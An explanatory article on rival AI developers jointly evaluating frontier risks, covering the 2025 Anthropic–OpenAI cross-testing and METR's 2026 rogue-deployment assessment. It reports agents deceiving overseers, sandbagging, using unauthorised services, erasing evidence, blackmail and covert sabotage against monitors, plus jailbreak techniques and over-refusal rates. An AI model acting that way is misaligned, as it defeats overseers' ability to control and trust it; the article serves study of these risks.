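# Joint Technical Evaluation of Frontier AI Risks Shared by Several Developers

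## What a joint evaluation is and why rival developers would want one

A joint evaluation is a technical assessment of risk that two or more parties commission, take part in or agree to rely on. In artificial intelligence, the parties are usually frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose models are among the most capable of their time. These companies compete for customers and staff, but they face some of the same dangers. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or it might deceive the people who supervise it. Some developers have therefore begun to test one another's models, have the same outside assessor carry out evaluations, and fund joint studies.

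### What an evaluation measures

Most evaluations of frontier models measure what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition of a capability from philosophy, saying that a system can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Much of the practical trouble comes from that "if", because a model that fails a virology test may lack the knowledge, or may have it but refuse to answer or misread the question. An assessor has to draw out the model's best effort before concluding that the capability is absent.

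A propensity is what a model tends to do when several courses are open to it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A model that can work this out may still take the $10 because it tends towards caution, or gamble on the $500 because it tends towards risk, and improving its arithmetic would not change either tendency. In tests of four such tendencies, models with similar capabilities performed differently, in ways that their propensities predicted. The distinction between capability and propensity matters for safety because a model that is able to deceive its supervisors calls for a different remedy from one that does so unprompted.

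Three more terms come up often. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its development, so a result from testing one checkpoint may not hold for the version that customers later use. Chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and an assessor who can read it may learn why a model did something. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which the assessor promises to keep what it learns confidential, except what the contract lets it reveal.

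### What an outside assessor can add

A developer's own staff normally test a model first. Many developers have adopted safety frameworks that require them to add safeguards, and then check that they work, if the model's capabilities exceed a set threshold. Outsiders can take part in the capability tests or the safeguard checks. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are developers, distinguishes three functions that outsiders can serve.

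Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the tests, which makes most sense when a model scored just below a threshold. Reruns often turn up coding errors, or scores that change when a question is slightly reworded. The assessor may instead examine the tests' design, asking for example whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Or the assessor may review the developer's whole argument from evidence to conclusion, looking for places where the developer treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

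Robustness means testing the same safety claim by different methods, which the assessor chooses. For example, METR, a non-profit that specialises in how well models work on their own, has its own sets of tasks, and Apollo Research, another non-profit, has its own tests for scheming. Robustness also includes adversarial testing, in which the assessor tries to break through the safeguards as a malicious user would.

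Supplementation means giving the developer expertise or extra staff, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the developer's internal use. This can improve the developer's tests considerably, but it gives outsiders very little reason to believe the results, because nobody has checked the developer's claims. A company that reports having "worked with external experts" may mean any of the three, and a reader should find out which.

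The Forum also allows that a sufficiently separate team inside the company can do open-ended robustness work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, argues instead that internal audit teams are not independent enough to give credible assurance. That view is more useful for joint evaluation, because a rival has no particular reason to trust another company's employees, however separate they are from the product teams.

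### Why the risk is shared and the evidence is not

Developers can share a risk in two ways, and both give each developer a selfish interest in the safety of its competitors' models. First, several developers' models can pose the risk in similar form. If one model's safeguards block a direct request for dangerous instructions but not a roundabout one, the next company's safeguards may well have the same weakness. Second, one developer's failure can harm the others. Brundage and colleagues point to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which set back the entire industry, including safer operators, and to the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which distrust spread across companies and lasted for years.

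Each developer knows its own test results, its near-misses and the warnings its staff raised, but it knows little about its rivals beyond what they choose to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that this makes an industry-wide danger hard to detect until something fails, whereas an assessor who works with several companies can notice the pattern and share the remedy. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that joint testing can catch blind spots specific to one laboratory and save companies from duplicating work.

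He also sees collaboration as a way out of a race. Every developer might prefer that all of them took more time over safety, but each fears losing ground if it slows down alone, which economists would call a collective action problem. A joint evaluation can make it easier for developers to see when a rival cuts corners, though the temptation to do so remains. A company that can verify its rivals' precautions has less reason to skimp on its own.

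Rivals still hesitate, most obviously because they want to protect trade secrets. An assessor may need to see how a company trained its model or built its safeguards, and one who visits several companies could carry knowledge between them, even unintentionally. The results can also be valuable to competitors. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between government AI institutes, warns that leaked results could steer a competitor towards research it would not otherwise have thought promising. Knowledge about safety is often hard to separate from knowledge about capability, because a good test for a dangerous skill also shows how to bring that skill out.

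Companies also fear an unfavourable comparison. Assessors use different tests, scoring rules and definitions of what counts as dangerous, so a developer that takes a demanding test may look worse than one that takes an easy one. Bad press about a disclosed incident also makes all developers less willing to disclose.

Free-riding is the problem most specific to joint work. Suppose three developers each pay $200,000 for a shared assessment and publish what they learn. A fourth developer can read the findings and benefit from any public confidence they create without paying anything. It also avoids the larger expense of fixing any problems the assessor might have found in its own model. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will carry the cost and the public will remain exposed to risks from the weakest. The last problem is competition law,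 under which agreements between rivals are suspect, especially agreements to hold back products.

### Five forms of joint evaluation

In mutual testing, developers examine each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, when each ran its own internal tests on the other's publicly released models. Developers have the skills and computers to do this testing and know what to look for, but they also compete with the company they are judging.

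A common assessor is one outside organisation that evaluates several developers. If the companies give it comparable access, it can partly solve the problem of unequal examinations by applying the same method to all of them. How well this works depends largely on the terms it has agreed with each company.

A pooled fund collects money from several funders and pays for studies of a risk that concerns them all. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research. Such a study may not involve any unreleased models, in which case developers can share its cost without showing one another anything confidential.

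The main government assessors are the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Both have tested models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues, they found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A government evaluation is joint when several governments' institutes test together, or when several developers agree to rely on one institute's findings.

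A standing body would be a permanent organisation, so developers would not have to negotiate each test afresh. The leading developers do not have one yet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the hoped-for launch was at the end of the year or in early 2027. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that it was still undecided whether the body would test models itself.

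In a full joint commission, several developers would choose an assessor together, agree on what it should examine, split the bill by a stated rule and decide in advance what to do with the findings. Each known case includes only some of these elements. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, outside evaluations almost always rested on confidential contracts between one developer and one assessor, negotiated afresh each time. Outsiders rarely see those contracts, so a fuller arrangement could exist without public notice.

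### Three costs

The assessment cost includes the staff, computing and access needed to carry out the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues give estimates that they describe as very uncertain. An audit that relies heavily on the company's own documents might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take several weeks to a few months. One in which the auditors gather direct evidence themselves over several months might cost $1 million or more. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year, and the most demanding version is not yet feasible.

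The mitigation cost is the cost of acting on the findings, including new safeguards, a delayed release and lost sales. For a company worth many billions of dollars, delaying an important model by a few months could easily cost more than any fee in the previous paragraph. The harm cost is the cost of damage if the risk comes about, including compensation and insurance. Much of it may fall on people who had no part in the decision, and some insurers have declined to cover any harms from AI.

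A cost allocation is a rule for dividing one of these costs among the parties, who must still agree on how to divide the others. If the three developers split their $600,000 bill equally and the assessor finds that only one company's model gives substantial help with biological weapons, the arrangement no longer looks fair, because that company alone must delay its release. A company that can foresee such a result has a motive to press for a narrower set of tests or a more lenient assessor. That motive comes almost entirely from the delay, not from its $200,000 share of the fee.

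### Four strands of independence

The same motive explains why an assessor's independence matters. One kind is financial independence, which an assessor has when its income does not depend on the parties it assesses. A fixed fee owed whatever the result helps, but the assessor may still hope for another contract. Some financial auditing rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. This test is hard to pass because there are so few frontier developers. An assessor with six equal clients and no other income draws nearly 17 percent from each. Pooling the money reduces any single company's influence, but the assessor's income still comes from the industry.

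A company that chooses its own assessor can also look for a lenient one, and Brundage and colleagues note that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

Control of access is a less familiar problem in accounting and may matter more in AI. The narrowest access lets the assessor send questions to a model and read the answers. Wider access can include the chain of thought, versions of the model without safeguards, the model's internal workings, company documents and interviews with staff. Access can be wider still for an embedded assessor, who works inside the developer for a period and can use its internal systems and talk to its staff. Opinions differ on how much access is enough. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary for the task, while Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy a sceptical outsider, with secure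 rooms and monitored computers to protect the developer's secrets. A problem with the Forum's position is that the company being assessed will often decide what is necessary.

The last issue is who controls publication. An assessor has editorial independence when it decides what to conclude and what to publish, subject at most to redaction, the removal of confidential information before a report appears. Redaction can also be used to hide embarrassing information, so one safeguard is to let the assessor read the full text and state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR has done for an Anthropic risk report.

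An assessor can be financially independent of developers and still depend on them for access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, so it does not need developers' fees. But where no law compels a developer to cooperate, the developer decides whether the institute sees an unreleased model, which version it sees and for how long. If the institute fell out with developers, it would have much less to test.

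## Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models, 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and on 27 August both published their results. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own under almost the same title. It is the best-documented case of rivals testing each other's models. The scores are now out of date. By December 2026, when the testing company Gray Swan compared current models, the two companies' entries included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The exercise is still worth studying for how two competitors evaluated each other's models.

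### Models, access and safeguards

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write out a chain of thought. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also reported results for its own models, so both reports cover the same six models. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. GPT-5 was not yet available.

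All six models were already on the market. Each company tested the other's through the public API, the interface that lets outside programmers send text to a model and receive its replies. The main difference from ordinary access was that each company relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have interrupted the tests. Neither company said which ones. The models kept any tendency to refuse requests that they had learned in training, so the tests examined that tendency with some of the external filtering relaxed. Bowman and colleagues caution that many of their findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, because it had extra instructions and filters of its own.

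The two companies did not have quite equal access to each other's models. Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and had to drop the tests that depended on it. But OpenAI printed passages of Claude's reasoning, including one in which Opus 4 planned how to explain away an unauthorised change without admitting to it. The access was narrow by the standards of outside testing, and neither company describes showing the other any unreleased checkpoints or internal documents.

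### What Anthropic found

Anthropic mostly measured propensities. Much of its evidence came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to help with any request. Starting from 250 short scenario instructions, the auditor played the user and invented the setting, such as a company's files or the controls of a city's water supply. Claude Opus 4 scored the transcripts, in nearly all cases without information about which model it was judging. Anthropic averaged the scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are meaningless because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of scenarios, and that only clear differences between models are informative.

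The models differed most clearly in how much they cooperated with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web or making improvised bombs, when encouraged to by the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Usually a direct request was enough. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 drew up a portfolio of risky, expensive funds for a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income, which would have raised the adviser's annual fees from about 0.97 percent to between 2.6 and 3.2 percent. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

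A cautious model may also refuse harmless requests. In these deliberately extreme scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4 percent of transcripts and Sonnet 4 in less than 1 percent. Since the two were similarly cautious about misuse, o3's extra refusals do not seem to have made it much safer.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. Anthropic found that every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. In the worst conversations, a simulated user described what looked like delusions, and the model would first suggest that the user seek help, then start to encourage the beliefs after a few turns. This was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4. After the auditor told it to emphasise empathy, even o3 accepted a cancer patient's claim that an oncologist was poisoning them, and it kept giving advice about evidence as the story grew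 to include several murders and organised crime.

Anthropic also used hand-built fictional scenarios to tempt models into harmful acts. In a modified version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 percent of samples and o4-mini in 1 percent. Because of the modifications, these figures cannot be compared with those for the other models, and Bowman and colleagues prefer to treat the scenarios as proof that such behaviour is possible. In SHADE-Arena, another set of tasks, each model had to do an ordinary job while completing a harmful side job unnoticed by a monitoring model. The Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its own software, which discarded the models' reasoning between turns and so made the OpenAI models less capable than they should have been.

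### What OpenAI found

OpenAI began with the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority that a model gives to its built-in rules, the developer's instructions and the user's requests. In one test, the system prompt contained a password and users tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. The Claude models were also the best of the six models at following their system prompt when a user pressed them to break it, slightly ahead of o3.

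Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in roughly 20 ways, for example by translating it or surrounding it with distracting instructions. One of the simplest disguises was to put the question in the past tense. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 answered a question about which tactics for promoting racism had worked best in the past, while o3 and o4-mini resisted. Both Claude models had worse raw scores than OpenAI's reasoning models, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. For instance, when asked how a landlord could hide discrimination from prospective tenants, Opus 4 replied with lawful screening criteria, and the grader counted that as a successful jailbreak.

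In tests for hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions and so made few false statements. This refusal rate is the most quoted number from the exercise. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and hallucinated more, but o3 also gave more than twice as many fully correct answers in the test about real people.

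On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so Claude was not more accurate when it answered. If one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 50 right, and another answers 30 and gets 15 right, both are right in half of the answers they give. The first gives more useful answers but also more false ones, and which is preferable depends on how much damage a false answer does. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought the right balance between answering and declining lay somewhere between the two companies, according to an iAfrica article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. The models had to answer from memory, and the questions became almost trivial when they could search the web.

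OpenAI tested for scheming, which here covers lying, deliberate underperformance and similar deceptions, using 13 scenarios it had designed with Apollo Research. In one, the model received an impossible programming task, and OpenAI checked whether it would claim to have finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and averaged the rates of scheming. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall, while o4-mini did poorly and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. Some models' reasoning included remarks that they might be taking a test, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

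### How the test affected the ranking

In Anthropic's long automated conversations, o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better. Anthropic then tried a different auditor, the Investigator Agent, which received only a general instruction to look for unsafe behaviour and tended to hold many short conversations rather than one long one. Anthropic ran it 50 times on each model. Most of what it found was again misuse, and the OpenAI models were again somewhat more willing to help. This time, however, Bowman and colleagues found no advantage for o3 over the Claude 4 models. The same company had tested the same models on the same general subject, but a customer's view of which model was safest could reasonably have depended on which set of results they saw. The two auditors differed in several ways, so it is hard to say why o3's lead disappeared.

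OpenAI found a similar problem when it told the models to act as a mathematics tutor who never reveals the answer, then tried to talk them into revealing it. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did very well, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did less well. But OpenAI's models can also take instructions through a separate developer message, which Claude lacked. When OpenAI included one, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98. OpenAI left these scores out of the main comparison so that every model would face the same conditions. That is fair in one sense, but the comparison then omits a protection that a sensible business would have used with GPT-4.1.

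Both companies said they were not aiming for an exact comparison, because each had better access to its own models and knew them better. Anthropic ran most of its tests through software built for Claude, which passed instructions for using tools as ordinary text. This put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 percent of all transcripts. Other choices worked against each company's own models. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, and some of its other prompts came from testers who had searched for weaknesses in particular models. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Tests built this way are good at finding faults their designers already know about, but may miss those peculiar to another company's model. The published scores do not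 show how far these biases offset each other.

### Is a rival a good assessor?

A rival, unlike a paid consultant, does not need to please the company it examines to win another contract. According to Fortune, Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, proposed in 2026 that companies get a week or two of early access to one another's new models so that "competitors can keep each other honest". Under his proposal, the government would step in only if a company ignored a security problem. He doubted that officials who do not work on frontier models could judge whether a model was fit for release.

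A company testing a competitor's model has some reason to find fault with it. If a bank is choosing between Claude and ChatGPT, a damaging report on one is worth money to the maker of the other. Mutual testing also creates the opposite pressure, because a company that writes a harsh report can expect one in return. These pressures do not necessarily cancel out, and a reader who sees a mild report cannot easily tell whether the model was safe or the tester held back.

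The strength of the fear of retaliation depends on the arrangement. In a single exchange with simultaneous publication, neither side can answer the other's report with a harsher one. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, showed each other their results before publication. Bowman and colleagues say this was to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. That is a good reason, and there is no evidence of another, but it also gave both sides an opportunity to soften what they had written. If the tests became yearly, each company would also have to consider how the other might respond in the next year's report. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, warns that two dominant laboratories certifying each other could raise barriers to newcomers without making anyone much safer.

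In 2025, Anthropic concluded that, overall, o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than its own models, and it attributed many of the OpenAI models' mistakes to its own software. OpenAI reviewed the jailbreak results by hand and reported that its grader had scored Claude unfairly. These findings were inconvenient for the companies that published them, which is some evidence of honesty. But honesty was easy in this case because the models were already public, no release depended on the outcome, and both companies stood to gain from looking responsible. Outsiders also cannot know whether either company left out a test it had run.

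Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in August, between the testing and the publication. Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Nothing suggests that this was a response to the test results, and both reports appeared anyway. But a company that can cut off its assessor over a commercial dispute has considerable power over that assessor. The dispute was also close to one of the main worries about rival testing, which is distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Ehsan points out that anyone who can put questions to a model can collect the outputs needed for this.

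Publishing the tests would ease part of this problem, because outsiders could repeat them and would have less need to trust the rival's motives. Anthropic was already doing so with SHADE-Arena and its blackmail scenarios. But developers can train their models to do well on a published test.

### Who paid, and what changed

Neither company mentions a fee or a shared budget, or says whether it charged the other for API use. Each seems to have supplied the staff and tests to examine the other's models in exchange for giving access to its own, so nobody's income depended on pleasing the company under assessment. The exchange was equal only if the two workloads were similar, and neither company published a figure for its own.

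Each run of the Investigator Agent took about half an hour, so 50 runs on each of six models come to roughly 150 hours. OpenAI's 13 scheming scenarios, at 100 runs each, required 1,300 runs per model. These are modest amounts of computing for companies of this size, and the staff time spent preparing the tests and reading transcripts may well have cost more. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, though it wanted more standard software for the next round. But Bowman and colleagues wrote of a "substantial logistical investment" and expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought that releasing test materials openly would be easier on a large scale.

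Each company remained responsible for mitigating risks in its own models. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements on sycophancy, hallucinations and misuse in GPT-5, which had come out in early August, weeks after the testing ended. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy, and that recent changes to its system prompts should reduce sycophancy further. Neither company attributed these changes to the other's findings, or reported delaying or withdrawing a model. The benefit to the tests themselves was clearer. Anthropic said the work had helped it hone its tools, and OpenAI said it had re-examined some of its own evaluations.

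### The second agreement

When the results came out, both sides hoped to do more joint testing. Zaremba told TechCrunch that this kind of collaboration was increasingly important (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, wanted it to become a "regular practice". Both companies planned to extend it to subjects such as bias and mental health, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

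Anthropic and OpenAI came close to a second round in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks that September, and a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms. Earlier that year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement that would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Neither would have kept the other's data. The agreement would have been a firmer commitment than a one-off pilot, without providing deeper access. Because it excluded unreleased models, it could not have served Musk's purpose of catching problems before release.

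Reports differ on what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days later Ehsan, relying on a summary by The AI Daily Brief, wrote that the deal had reached the contract stage and then been "abandoned for unknown reasons". The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits Ehsan's version better, though his account is second-hand.

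Ehsan's own explanation is legal risk. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing that the model is dangerous, anyone the model later harms could use the warning as evidence in court. Musk also said that the liability would be enormous. Companies that stay out of mutual testing never receive such warnings, so a more careful company that takes part accepts a legal risk that its competitors avoid. Ehsan concludes that rival testing will almost certainly have to be compulsory to last. This is a plausible reason for a lawyer to advise against signing, but nobody has shown that it is why these talks failed.

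No second exchange had become public by late 2026. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, none of them a rival developer (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Earlier that year, METR, one of the four evaluators, had assessed four companies itself so that none of them had to judge a competitor.

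## METR's assessment of four companies, 2026

Between February and May 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents inside their own companies. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing and running software, with little human help. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information they do not normally publish. The exercise, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), is the closest existing case of several developers submitting to one technical assessment. It falls short of a full joint commission because METR designed it and relied on donations to fund its work, and nothing suggests that the companies negotiated the terms with one another.

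METR assessed loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. It concentrated on what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to speed up a program, and the agent might start a second copy of itself on the company's computers to get more done. If the copy were still running a week later without anyone knowing, it would be a small rogue deployment. A more robust one might spread over many machines and survive the company's attempts to shut it down.

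### From private access to a public report

METR had been planning such an assessment since at least the autumn of 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the idea grew out of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR planned to assess each company at regular intervals and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. It then needed agreements that the companies would sign, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on them.

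The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. This access was much deeper than Anthropic and OpenAI had given each other in 2025. The companies also answered questions about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. Some told METR about incidents that had never become public. An assessor can test a model itself but is less able to check a company's statement about how it trained that model, so METR had to take part of the evidence on trust.

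METR also ran its own evaluations. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists four METR benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's other sources were tests of public models, the documents that developers publish with new models, and a separate exercise inside Anthropic. It then wrote a private report for each company.

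Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. METR says it shared the draft as a courtesy, not to seek approval, though it made minor corrections and added some information in response to comments. The public report came out on 19 May and is more than 300 pages long.

Each company could therefore see METR's private assessment of it before deciding what outsiders would learn, so it knew what was at stake when it decided. People are also more willing to hand over sensitive documents if they can decide about publication later.

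### Why METR assessed companies and not single models

Outside evaluations usually take place shortly before a developer releases a model. They can miss much of the risk, because developers use their best models internally before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic was using internally but had not put on general sale. An agent that writes code for a developer works close to very large amounts of computing power and to the development of the next model. A test just before release would come too late if the agent misbehaved during this work.

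Testing only the model also leaves out how the company uses and monitors it. Whether an agent could misbehave without being stopped depends on the permissions staff give it, who reads its logs and how quickly someone would investigate. Two companies running equally capable models with equally bad tendencies could therefore face quite different risks. For this reason, METR assessed each company as a whole and designed a process it could repeat at intervals, whether or not anyone was launching a product.

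This choice may also have made the assessment easier to agree to. A company that submits a model for testing just before release may have to delay it if the result is bad, but METR's report wasn't tied to any launch. This also meant that no decision depended on the report, so a company that disliked the findings could carry on as before.

A periodic report also goes out of date. METR published its findings just over nine weeks after the assessment window closed, by which time the companies may have replaced the agents it described. METR recognised this limitation and expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop in the following months.

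### Means, motive and opportunity

METR examined whether the companies' internal agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to do so despite the companies' safeguards. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Retellings have tended to omit the word "plausibly". 80,000 Hours, for example, said that models now have the means, the motive and the opportunity.

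The evidence about means was uneven. Agents did well on tasks where they could easily check their progress, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making software run faster. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR found that agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, the most capable models also completed almost all of METR's software engineering tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

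The same agents were poor at planning and concealment. A METR researcher collected 16 strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring that would work and 16 that would not, and asked models to tell them apart. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance. The result is more reassuring because recognizing a good strategy is easier than inventing one. 80,000 Hours also reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible, made nothing in four runs.

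Both results fit METR's explanation that agents are much weaker when they cannot improve by trial and error. An agent trying to make a program faster can run it, see how long it takes and try again. An agent hiding from an investigation may get only one attempt, and its mistakes may give it away.

To assess motive, METR relied mainly on how agents had behaved when given difficult work. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents came from published documents, the companies' private reports and METR's own tests. METR rated each one on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection.

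In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had no credit left. It reasoned that the scoring checked only the output, so it found and used another model that someone was offering free online. In another case, an agent obtained the answers to a problem and then made its own answer a little worse, because a perfect score might look suspicious. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase the evidence.

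Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one programming task. METR had made that task very hard, and companies report much lower rates in their own tests, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the model cheats on ordinary jobs. The count of 44 incidents has no denominator, and a company that looks harder for misbehaviour, or is more willing to admit it, will contribute more cases.

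METR gave little weight to benchmarks of propensity and to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour, the kind of evidence Anthropic had mostly relied on in its 2025 tests of OpenAI's models. The incidents come from agents doing real or realistic work, but they show only that agents overstep their instructions to finish a task or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. A rogue deployment by agents like those in the incidents would most likely be an attempt to get more computing power for their work.

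On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could be evaded. METR was reassured mainly because the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which gives a monitor that reads the chain of thought a good chance of seeing a plan before the agent carries it out. METR based this assessment on how the companies had built the models, how the models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Those statements matter because reasoning trained to look good may no longer reveal what the model is doing.

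Further evidence about opportunity came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a disloyal model. He concluded that such a model might take some early steps unnoticed, but that the company would catch it within days or at most weeks and could reverse most of what it had done. A member of Anthropic's staff had arranged this work separately from the four-company assessment. Nobody had tested the other three companies in the same way, so his findings do not show that Anthropic was less secure than they were.

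### What the companies could withhold

Under the pilot agreements, companies had no right to approve the public report, so they could object to a conclusion but could not stop METR from publishing it. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some evaluation reports for review and approval.

Each company could remove non-public information about itself or have it anonymised. METR noted this in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it concedes was a subjective judgement. It also says that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, without any note to the reader. METR states at the start of the report that, apart from the exceptions noted, nobody redacted anything important to the conclusions. Readers therefore learn something about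 whether the missing facts would have changed METR's conclusions, but have little basis for making that judgement themselves.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the work with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, has since argued in a personal capacity that the evidence itself should be public (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra, 2026). She thinks the science of loss of control is too young for outsiders to rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could mark true or false. If that is right, an assessor's approval is worth less than it would be in accounting, where the profession largely agrees on what the figures mean. Researchers who disagree with METR need the underlying facts to make their case.

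For METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could always disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It could also publish its broadest conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. More was missing than in the pilot, but the public had a better idea of what it was.

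METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

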